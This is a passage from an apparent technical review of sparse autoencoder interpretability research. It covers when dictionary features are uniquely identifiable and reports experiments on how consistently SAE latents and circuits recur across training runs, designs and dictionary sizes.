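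The reason is easiest to see when k is small. If k is 1, every sample lies on one of m lines through the origin, so any other dictionary that fits the samples needs a direction along each line. If k is 2, the samples lie on planes, one for each pair of directions, and another dictionary has to reproduce the same planes. The plane for directions 1 and 2 meets the plane for directions 1 and 3 only along direction 1, and overlaps like this determine the individual directions. If directions 1 and 2 always appeared together and never with any other direction, there would be just one plane containing them, and any two different directions in that plane could replace them.

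The distinctness condition matters even if the dictionary is already known. Take the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The vector (2, 1) is 2 times the first plus 1 times the second, but it is also 1 times the first plus 1.41 times the third. Both versions use two directions. An analyst will see different active features depending on which version the method returns.

Hillar and Sommer also show that, if the strengths are random, k + 1 samples for each possible set of k directions are enough. The total is (k + 1) × C(m, k), where C(m, k) is the number of such sets. With four directions and two active at a time, that is 3 × 6 = 18 samples. With 4,096 directions and 40 active, a realistic size for a small SAE, it is about 10⁹⁸. No training run will come near this number, so the theorem can't guarantee that real SAEs succeed. It doesn't show that they must fail either, because the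 number is sufficient but not necessary.

A later paper, *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016), extends the result to noisy data. It shows that a dictionary that fits the samples closely must be close to the true one. The result still requires distinct directions and varied samples.

### Results for sparse autoencoders

An SAE is cruder than these theorems assume. Its simple encoder can get the features' strengths wrong, and training may stop at a solution that isn't the best. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed a simplified SAE that uses the same matrix to encode and decode, and found that it generally fails to recover the true features unless they are so rare that two are almost never present at once.

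In one of their examples, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The network stores the first on one axis and the other two in opposite directions on a second axis, so its activations are (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2). The SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which understates the second feature and misses the third. A better encoder couldn't have recovered the true strengths, because the example breaks the distinctness condition and strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would have produced the same activations.

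Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, set a more modest goal. They call an SAE nearly identifiable if separate training runs must give almost the same directions and strengths, up to order and sign. They prove that this holds if reconstruction error is low, directions that occur together are close to perpendicular, and features appear in varied combinations and with varied strengths. Unlike the classical condition, theirs applies only to combinations that occur in the data. They also prove that two SAEs with the same directions can still activate different ones on the same input, so a stable dictionary does not guarantee near identifiability.

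The classical theorem compares dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, but nobody knows the right values for a language model. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) addresses this gap. Suppose the true dictionary has M directions and needs at most K of them for any input, and the inputs cover every combination of K directions richly enough. Then every exact dictionary, whatever its size, needs at least K directions for some inputs, and one with fewer than M directions in total needs at least 2K for some inputs.

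From the same assumptions, they predict that an SAE too small to recover every true feature will, with suitable sparsity, recover the most common ones first, and that larger SAEs will keep these and add rarer ones. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different texts shared 26–59% of their directions, while the baseline, principal component analysis, shared at most 15%. We would expect these results if the models had true features of this kind, but also if sparse training kept finding the same convenient combinations.

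### Which conditions real networks may break

Directions in real networks may be too similar to guarantee a unique decomposition, which is one reason Barez and colleagues call identifiability a "stubborn issue" for SAEs. Curved features make this worse. If a network represents a quantity as a curve, an SAE can cover it with many latents that have nearly parallel directions, as *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes. Because a curve can be divided into any number of pieces, there is then no fixed number of directions to recover.

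Nor do features vary independently. A text about dalmatians is also about dogs, so the dalmatian feature never appears without the dog feature. Write their strengths as z₂ and z₁ and their directions as a₂ and a₁. Peng and colleagues point out that for any λ ≥ 0

z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

The right-hand side gives the dalmatian feature a different direction and the dog feature a different strength, but the total is the same and each feature is active on the same texts as before. So the data may determine when a specific feature is active without determining its direction, and most matching scores compare directions.

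The analyst also has to choose how many latents may be active. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that SAEs learn incorrect features when this number is wrong, and concluded that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

It is hard to tell from theory how much these problems matter in practice, but Nelson and colleagues tested SAEs on both artificial data and real activations. On artificial data, one of their improved SAEs learned nearly the same directions across runs, with an average cosine of 0.999 between matched latents. On activations from Pythia-160M, the average was 0.797, slightly below a standard SAE's 0.813. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training, since the improved SAE had the lowest reconstruction error of those they tried on Pythia. But that error was still 0.148, compared with 0.001 on the artificial data that best matched their assumptions, so real activations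 may not be sums of 40 directions from a list of 4,096.

### Red and blue cubes and eggs

Even a perfectly trained SAE can fail to recover the variables the network uses. The AI researcher Lawrence Chan gives the example of a model that names four kinds of object: red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs. One layer represents the object's colour and shape, and the next layer uses both to determine the name.

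Let r, b, c and e be perpendicular unit vectors for red, blue, cube and egg. The activation vector for a red cube is r + c, which has length √2. An SAE could learn a direction for each of the four properties, or it could learn one for each object, such as (r + c)/√2 for a red cube.

| | Property latents | Object latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 4 | 4 |
| Latents active for a red cube | 2 | 1 |
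| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of strengths | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the data exactly, so the sparsity penalty decides between them, and it is lower for the objects. No dictionary of length-one directions can write r + c with a smaller sum, because r + c has length √2 and steps with a smaller total length can't reach it. An SAE that limits the number of active latents instead of their sum doesn't favour the properties either, since it needs two of them for every object. A comment on the forum post *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* makes the same comparison of 2 with √2 for pairs of features from two groups.

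This is consistent with the uniqueness theorems, which don't apply to data this uniform. Red and cube always have strength 1 when they appear together, so all the red cubes sit at a single point instead of filling a plane. If some were pale and others vivid, r and c would appear in different proportions, and one object latent could no longer reproduce all the red cubes. Even a mixture of object latents with positive strengths could not reproduce a patch of red with no shape, because that requires r alone.

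Peng and colleagues make the same point with the invented word "sidewalktree". The word works for someone who only ever sees trees beside sidewalks, but it is poorly suited to describing a tree on its own. Similarly, the combined latent is useful only as long as its parts rarely appear separately.

The size of the dictionary matters too. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, an SAE needs 200 latents for the properties but 10,000 for the objects that combine them. Only a wide SAE has enough latents for the objects, so two analysts who choose different widths might find different features in the same layer.

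Suppose two researchers study this layer. The first asks how the model represents colour and looks for a direction that separates red objects from blue ones. Activations along r are 1 for every red object and 0 for every blue one. The second asks how the model recognises red cubes. Activations along (r + c)/√2 are 1.41 for red cubes, 0.71 for red eggs and blue cubes, and 0 for blue eggs, so a threshold of 1 picks out the red cubes. The first researcher reports a colour feature and the second an object feature. Both classifiers are perfect, but neither shows which variable the next layer uses.

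A matching score might not reveal the disagreement. The cosine between r and (r + c)/√2 is 0.71, and every pair has this cosine if we match red with red cube, cube with blue cube, blue with blue egg, and egg with red egg. All four pairs pass the 0.7 cut-off that many SAE studies use, although the property latents fire on half of the objects and the object latents on a quarter.

To tell the two accounts apart, a researcher has to test the network on objects other than those four. If the next layer uses colour separately, it should still respond to the redness of a red cylinder, whereas a list of four objects predicts nothing about cylinders. Researchers can try every possible input in a tiny network, but not in a language model. Chan thinks neither list has to be wrong, since either can be useful depending on the purpose.

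### Features that do not add up

A network might also use both lists at once. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues that a model's features don't have to add up to its activations, even if the model can read each feature as a single number along a direction.

Bushnaq imagines a language model with features for 1,000 animals in a space of only 50 dimensions, whose axes stand for attributes such as size and furriness. "Elephant" is a particular combination of the 50 attributes. Some circuits read the elephant direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read the size direction, which the model also uses for houses and economies. The model therefore computes with all 1,050 features (1,000 animals and 50 attributes).

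The animal features, each multiplied by its direction, add up to the activation vector, and so do the attribute features. If an analyst puts both sets in one dictionary, the sum is twice the activation vector. The same happens with the red cube, where the properties contribute r + c and the object contributes another r + c. Halving all the strengths fixes the total, but then a circuit that reads "elephant" appears to get half its input from the elephant latent and the rest from 50 attribute latents. A dictionary of animals alone avoids the double counting, but a circuit that reads size then appears to depend on 1,000 animals.

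One objection is that only the attributes are real units, because an elephant here is just a bundle of them. If the usual attributes define an elephant, the model could not represent a small, pink elephant as "elephant" plus unusual attributes. Bushnaq accepts this limit but replies that particular circuits still depend on the elephant direction. Someone who describes the network in terms of attributes will see 50 connections and may not recognise that they form one simple rule.

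This thought experiment shows that treating activations as a sum of features, as an SAE does, is an extra assumption. It doesn't show that any real model works like the imagined one, though Bushnaq guesses that such cases are common. Instead of decomposing activations, Bushnaq would split the network's computations into simple circuits and then look at which directions each circuit reads and writes.

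### Agreement between methods and truth

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem in terms of equivalence classes, which are sets of explanations that we can't distinguish with the available evidence. An identifiability theorem establishes how large this class is. A method that meets the theorem's conditions finds the class but doesn't determine which member describes the network. Low reconstruction error alone leaves a very large class, because an autoencoder can mix its internal variables in any reversible way and unmix them before the output. A sparsity penalty makes the class smaller, but several sparse dictionaries may still score about equally well.

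The example of the cubes and eggs shows that complete agreement can still be misleading. The object dictionary gives the lowest possible penalty, so every well-trained SAE with four latents and a penalty on their sum should find it. SAEs trained from different seeds would agree perfectly, and so would different SAE designs with the same kind of penalty. If the network computes with colour and shape, they would all find the same wrong features.

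Agreement looks like stronger evidence than this in experiments on artificial data. *Beyond SAEs* found that the methods that agreed most across seeds also came closest to the true directions. The correlation was 0.90 for the directions and 0.99 for their strengths. But each artificial activation was built as a sparse sum of independently chosen directions, so the data were guaranteed to satisfy the assumption that all the methods shared. The paper cautions that consistency does not establish that a method has recovered the truth.

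Disagreement between runs also doesn't necessarily mean that one of them is wrong, because a network may have more than one correct list of features. In Bushnaq's example it has two, and a method that returned animals would be as right as one that returned attributes. Nelson and colleagues treat agreement between runs as a "bare minimum", arguing that two different candidate mechanisms can't both be correct. That follows if the network has only one list of features.

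Different kinds of evidence can shrink the equivalence class. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. For the cubes, the equivalent test would be an intervention that changes only colour, on a shape absent from the SAE's training data. Agreement between methods is also stronger evidence if they don't share an assumption that could have produced it. A probe trained to detect colour has no sparsity penalty, so it avoids the bias towards whole objects that the penalty creates, but it will return a colour direction whether or not the network uses colour in its computation.

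## Experiments where the right answer is known

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features or circuits, so when two methods disagree, researchers have no known answer to check them against. They get around this by making part of the problem artificial. They can use a network small enough to test every possible explanation, build activations from features they chose, or give a real model sentences whose properties they know.

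### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained small networks to compute logic functions and counted the explanations that passed the field's usual tests. Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. An explanation has to identify the logic gates the network uses and the neurons that implement them.

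One strategy is to find a circuit and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tried every sub-network and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then searched each one layer by layer for logic gates that matched the neurons' activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

Another strategy is to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. The researchers took a formula for XOR, such as "A or B, but not both", and looked for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. They accepted a mapping from the formula to the network only if its interchange intervention accuracy was perfect. They tried only two formulas on this network and found 159 such mappings, with at least one for each formula.

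The researchers repeated the experiment with hidden layers of two to five neurons. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping. If anything, the circuit counts are too low, because the search skipped circuits that kept 70% or more of the network.

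These totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, in which two neurons, P and Q, feed the output. In the first interpretation, the output is "not P", and in the second it is "Q and not P". These two gates give different outputs only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens under either interpretation. Other interpretations differ in where the analyst sets the threshold between 0 and 1. Neuron Q has three activation levels, so it counts as a different gate depending on which two levels the threshold falls between.

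Some of the disagreement is real, though. In the same network, either of two neurons in the first hidden layer can serve as "A or B", so two researchers could agree on the formula but point to different neurons. The algorithm was much less ambiguous than its location in the network, since only 4 of the 56 XOR formulas enumerated fit this network, and two of those use the same neurons with the 0s and 1s swapped.

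Results from these networks are hard to extrapolate to language models. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as functions were added, but stopped falling at about four functions. The number may have fallen because the network had less spare capacity. Language models learn far more tasks but also have far more units, and the experiments don't show which difference matters more. The researchers also trained a larger network, with two layers of 128 neurons, to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, but those layers had only three neurons each.

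### Whether stricter tests would remove the rivals

Méloux and colleagues offer several responses to their result, the most permissive being that multiple explanations may be fine if they all help people predict or control the network. This response is less useful for comparing two tasks, because the overlap between their circuits could depend on which of many valid circuits each search returned.

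The researchers doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough to settle on a single one, since one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the whole network and justify whatever it leaves out. In the XOR network, an explanation that used one "A or B" neuron would then have to mention the other, which might merge some of the rival explanations, but they did not count the explanations again under this rule. They also recommend testing explanations against several criteria at once, and they accept that a unique answer may be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations that make identical predictions from different basic quantities.

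Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tried a stricter test on small language models. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting the 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for new questions, so the neurons had passed the usual tests. But replacing their activations with their values from other questions changed almost nothing. The model needed a nearly constant signal from these neurons, and there was no evidence that they carried information about the country.

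Even under stricter tests, different sets of neurons may each be enough to produce the same effect. Yavuz also used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the answer, Scar. Patching in 12 neurons' activations from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" made the model rank Simba above Scar. Across three models, this worked in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two non-overlapping subsets of the patched neurons were each enough. Such pairs were more common when the model had been less confident in its original answer. Patching in activations from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect came from disrupting the model.

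Different circuits may also be versions of the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated text from five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but a core shared by most of them kept at least 99% of their performance in all but the smallest model. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Ablations had already shown that copying and recall used different components, and the tests correctly distinguished the two.

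The competing explanations that Méloux and colleagues found may therefore be less worrying in language models if many of them are interchangeable. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) also tested whether its circuits were interchangeable and found that they were not.

### Recovering features that the experimenter chose

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs, giving each the correct number of latents and target for how many should be active.

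When every feature was equally common, three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none of the features, although they explained about 67% of the variation in the activations. BatchTopK recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

In a more realistic version, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs 7–9%, while all four explained about 71% of the variation. Nearly all the features they found were common ones, which account for most feature activity. In this experiment, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of the activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An SAE like this could be useful for studying common features but would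 probably miss a rare one.

Features in real networks are unlikely to be random and independent. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger artificial dataset, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, where some features tend to occur together and others appear only alongside a more general feature. None of the five SAE designs tested recovered the features perfectly. One of them, Matching Pursuit, improved its reconstruction by exploiting the overlap between features without learning the features themselves.

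Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a design that fails on artificial data is unlikely to work on a real model, because the artificial activations really are sums of directions. This argument holds only if the artificial data are easier than real activations in every respect. Korznikov and colleagues' data may not be, because their features are packed so tightly that a typical one has a neighbour at a cosine of about 0.35, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench.

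Results also vary with the setup. Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, but came last among the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues ran on the same benchmark with different settings. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), such tests establish recovery only for the kind of data the experimenter generated.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

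For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues used a different check. If the usual measures of SAE quality reward learned features, then an SAE that can't learn them properly should score badly. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B with one part held at or near its random starting values:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions stay random.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the decoder directions can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
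- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions stay random.

For BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the average scores were as follows.

| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Detecting a concept with one latent (chance is 0.50) | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

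Korznikov and colleagues also scored how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent fires. The soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. The researchers conclude that these tests can't confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features, but they call this a criticism of the tests, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

The interpretability comparison is weaker than it looks because the score depends only on when a latent fires. The encoder determines that, and a soft-frozen SAE's encoder is free to learn. The frozen encoder is a fairer test of whether random latents look meaningful, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. Soft-frozen directions aren't entirely random either. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting direction.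 When the researchers raised the minimum cosine with the starting direction to 0.95, which lowers the maximum cosine with such a feature to about 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.68. This result is stronger evidence that an SAE can pass the editing test without directions that closely match features.

An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on the editing test, because the test averages success at changing the target fact with success at preserving the others. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variation and still scored 0.485, while the fully trained SAEs scored about 0.53. Similar scores on that model are therefore weak evidence about the features. Across all the layers and models, the partly random SAEs came close, but full training gave significantly better results in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept detection and 20 of 30 on editing.

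In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked some of the standard tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) against SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. Two tests that measure the effect of removing selected latents proved unreliable, and one of them tended to give lower scores the longer an SAE trained. The most reliable test was a version of concept detection that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual 5. Chanin couldn't check the interpretability and editing tests this way because they require real language.

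Separate evidence weighs against relying on interpretability scores. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, had scores similar to those of SAEs trained on normal models. Two teams could therefore both find latents with convincing descriptions even if those latents had nothing to do with what the network learned.

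### Separating concepts whose labels are known

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used real language models but controlled the text. They generated about 382,000 training sentences from a grammar and labelled each for voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also correlate the labels, for example by making most science sentences positive. They then trained probes and several kinds of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

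The probes detected their own concept almost perfectly and other concepts no better than chance. They also tracked the labels better than the best single SAE latent did, until the correlation between two labels in the training data reached about 0.9. Unlike SAEs, probes learn from the labels, so the two methods had different information.

Most SAE latents responded to only one of the concepts, but each concept was spread over many latents. A probe's performance generally levelled off only once it could use about ten latents. So one researcher might report a single direction for positive sentiment and another ten latents, even if both had found the same information.

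Mueller and colleagues then tested whether they could change one concept at a time. For each label, they took the latent that tracked it best, set it to five times its maximum activation, and used probes at the model's last layer to measure the effect on every label. They define

selectivity = size of the effect on the target label / total size of the effects on labels of other concepts

The table shows average selectivity when the correlation between the science and positive labels in the SAE's training data was 0.1 or 0.9. Sparse shift SAEs learn from the differences between pairs of activations.

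| SAE type | Pythia-70M, 0.1 | Pythia-70M, 0.9 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.1 | Gemma-2-2B, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

All the averages are below 1, so the side effects together were typically larger than the intended effect. These side effects were spread over seven to nine other labels, so the average one was smaller than the intended effect. It was a little under half the size at a selectivity of 0.29 and about 15% of the size at 0.84. Some individual latents were much more selective than average.

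The side effects came from individual latents, each of which affected several concepts, and not from interactions between latents. When the researchers steered two latents at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98.

A stricter test therefore rejected latents that had looked well separated, but it did not identify better ones. The test also has limits. Steering at five times the maximum activation pushes a latent far outside its normal range, and steering one latent changes only part of a concept that is spread over ten. The grammar covers only four simple concepts. The labels describe the sentences, not how the model organises concepts. If a model already associates science with positive language, steering a latent that accurately represents the model's concept of science could change both.

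The results still give a reason to compare circuits carefully. Mueller and colleagues point out that two mechanisms can affect the same behaviour even if they share no parts, so a lack of overlap doesn't prove that they are independent. To test for independence, researchers have to change each mechanism and measure the effect on the output.

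## Repeating one method on one network

If a study of sums and a study of dates report different latents, the two tasks may rely on different parts of the network, or training a second SAE may have produced different latents. To separate these explanations, researchers train two SAEs on the same activations and change only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. The network and the data are identical, so any difference between the two sets of latents comes from the method.

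### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP block of Llama 3 8B, using different random seeds. They counted a latent as having a counterpart in another SAE if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same latent there, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only about 30% of latents had one. In SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on an MLP block of Pythia-160M, 42% did.

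Training more SAEs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a counterpart. With nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The best-fitting curve for this share levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would stay unique however many SAEs the researchers trained.

These orphans, as Paulo and Belrose call them, often look like good features. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model's description of it scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it fired. The latent assigned to it in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have found the country-name feature. On average, though, latents that recurred in more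 runs had better descriptions.

Overlap fell when the dictionary was larger or more latents were active at once, and rose with longer training. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a stronger effect from the number of active latents. For each number of active latents, they trained three SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, and they called a latent stable if its decoder direction had a match in both other runs. They found that 64% of latents were stable with 64 active, 56% with 128, and 3.4% with 256. With 256 active, 69% of the latents never fired, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

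The type of SAE also affects how consistently latents reappear across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. ReLU SAEs are trained with a penalty on the sum of the latents' activation strengths. JumpReLU SAEs learn a firing threshold for each latent, and hierarchical TopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity. In the table, a stable latent reappears in at least 95% of the other runs, and an unstable one in at most 5%.

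| SAE type | Active latents | Variation explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical TopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 90% | 50% | 12% |

The ReLU SAE has the most repeatable latents, but it reconstructs the activations least accurately. Poorer reconstruction doesn't fully account for its stability, because 76% of latents were stable in a ReLU SAE that explained 86% of the variation, about as much as the TopK SAE. The ReLU SAE needed 91 active latents to reach that level, and the TopK SAE used 32.

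Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more repeatable than TopK ones, but Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, found the opposite. They trained seven types of SAE on Pythia-160M and, for each type, kept the settings that gave the highest agreement between seeds. TopK was among the most repeatable, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between matched latents. Many latents in their ReLU SAE rarely fired, and these matched poorly. According to Brzozowski and Chung, Paulo and Belrose have suggested that different numbers of dead latents may explain part of the conflict. Until someone resolves the conflict, claims that one design is more repeatable than another apply only to the settings tested.

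An average of 0.80 also doesn't mean that 80% of latents recurred. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAE, 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, a condition much easier to meet than Paulo and Belrose's. Song and colleagues' dictionary was also half the size of the one that gave 42%.

All of these figures may overstate how well runs agree, because Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each fed the same data to every run in the same order. Lim and colleagues think this probably makes the dictionaries easier to match. Two laboratories studying the same model would normally use different text.

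### Dictionaries of different sizes

Two teams may also choose different dictionary sizes. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tests whether SAEs of any size find a list of units that is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into others. The team trained eight ReLU SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. Between SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents had a match with a decoder cosine similarity above 0.7, so these SAEs were much more repeatable than Paulo and Belrose's.

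To test completeness, Leask and colleagues used a method they call stitching. They added the contribution of one latent from a larger SAE to the output of a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell if the latent supplied information that the smaller SAE lacked, and rose if the smaller SAE already represented that information, because the stitched output then included it twice. A latent's highest cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE predicted the outcome fairly well, and adding latents below about 0.7 usually reduced the error.

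By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 latents in one SAE were new compared with the SAE of 768 latents. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of the new latents fired on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latent in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On text where the new latent was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE had largely left out "make sure" rather than describing it more coarsely.

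The researchers swapped the other latents instead of adding them. They linked every latent in the larger SAE to the latents it closely resembled in the smaller one, then replaced each linked group as a whole. In some groups, one broad latent split into several narrow ones. In others, a latent in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, as if it combined them.

This suggested that large dictionaries contain compound latents. To check, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE instead of on the network's activations. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the direction for Albert Einstein from latents for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. For rugby, the latents included sport, Ireland and words starting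 with R.

Given descriptions of the pieces, a language model picked the original latent's description from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. So a researcher with a small dictionary may report "scientist" and "German" where one with a large dictionary reports "Einstein", from the same layer of the same model.

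The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete is stronger than the evidence that large ones aren't atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variation in the latents' directions. Its own sparsity constraint could also push it toward convenient pieces, just as sparsity pushes an ordinary SAE to use one latent for red cubes instead of separate latents for "red" and "cube". And even if a direction splits neatly, a later circuit may use the whole direction, as in Bushnaq's elephant example.

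### What the unstable latents contribute

If unstable latents make little difference to the network, their failure to recur matters less. To test how much difference they make, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 64 active latents. They removed random sets of latents from an SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. They also patched the damaged reconstruction into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

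Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, on about 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. The researchers therefore removed four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage on both measures, so rarity alone can't explain the result.

Stable and unstable latents also respond to different things. Many unstable latents had descriptions such as "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words", while stable ones had descriptions such as "the phrase 'so as to' and similar constructions". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones.

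The researchers repeated the whole procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights. As in the earlier work on untrained transformers, the latents' descriptions could still score well, but the share of stable latents fell sharply. Repeatability depends on something the network learned, so it is a useful check on descriptions that only sound convincing.

However, these are averages over ordinary text. An unstable latent that barely affects the average loss could still matter a lot on the few inputs where it fires, and a monitor for a rare behaviour might depend on a latent like this.

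Longer training doesn't remove the problem. The unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens. It also differed between networks, ranging from 0.5% to 4% in Gemma-2-2B but reaching 47% in one layer of Pythia-160M with a large dictionary.

The decoder directions of unstable latents lie in a similar subspace across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues found the subspace that best summarised the unstable directions from one run, then tested it on those from other runs. It summarised them almost as well as the directions it was fitted to. This suggests that runs with different seeds divide the same region of activation space in different ways.

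The region is large, though. The unstable directions spread over the equivalent of about 60% of the layer's 768 dimensions, compared with 80% for the stable ones. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length, so two runs would overlap heavily by chance. In a more informative test, the researchers trained a linear classifier on one run to recognise unstable latents from their directions, and it worked nearly as well on another run. The unstable latents therefore lie in a recognisable part of the space, even though their individual directions differ between runs.

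### A synthetic model of unstable latents

To see whether a shared subspace is enough to make latents unstable, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in four steps:

1. They chose 80 random directions in a 32-dimensional space as ordinary features.
2. They added 20 features that all lie in one plane, making each a mixture of the same two vectors.
3. They built each activation by picking 8 of the 100 features at random and adding them together, each with strength 1.
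4. They trained TopK SAEs on these activations from several seeds, then compared the latents with each other and with the true features.

In nearly every run, the SAEs recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched the true features poorly. But the subspaces these latents spanned in different runs were clearly more similar to each other than random subspaces are.

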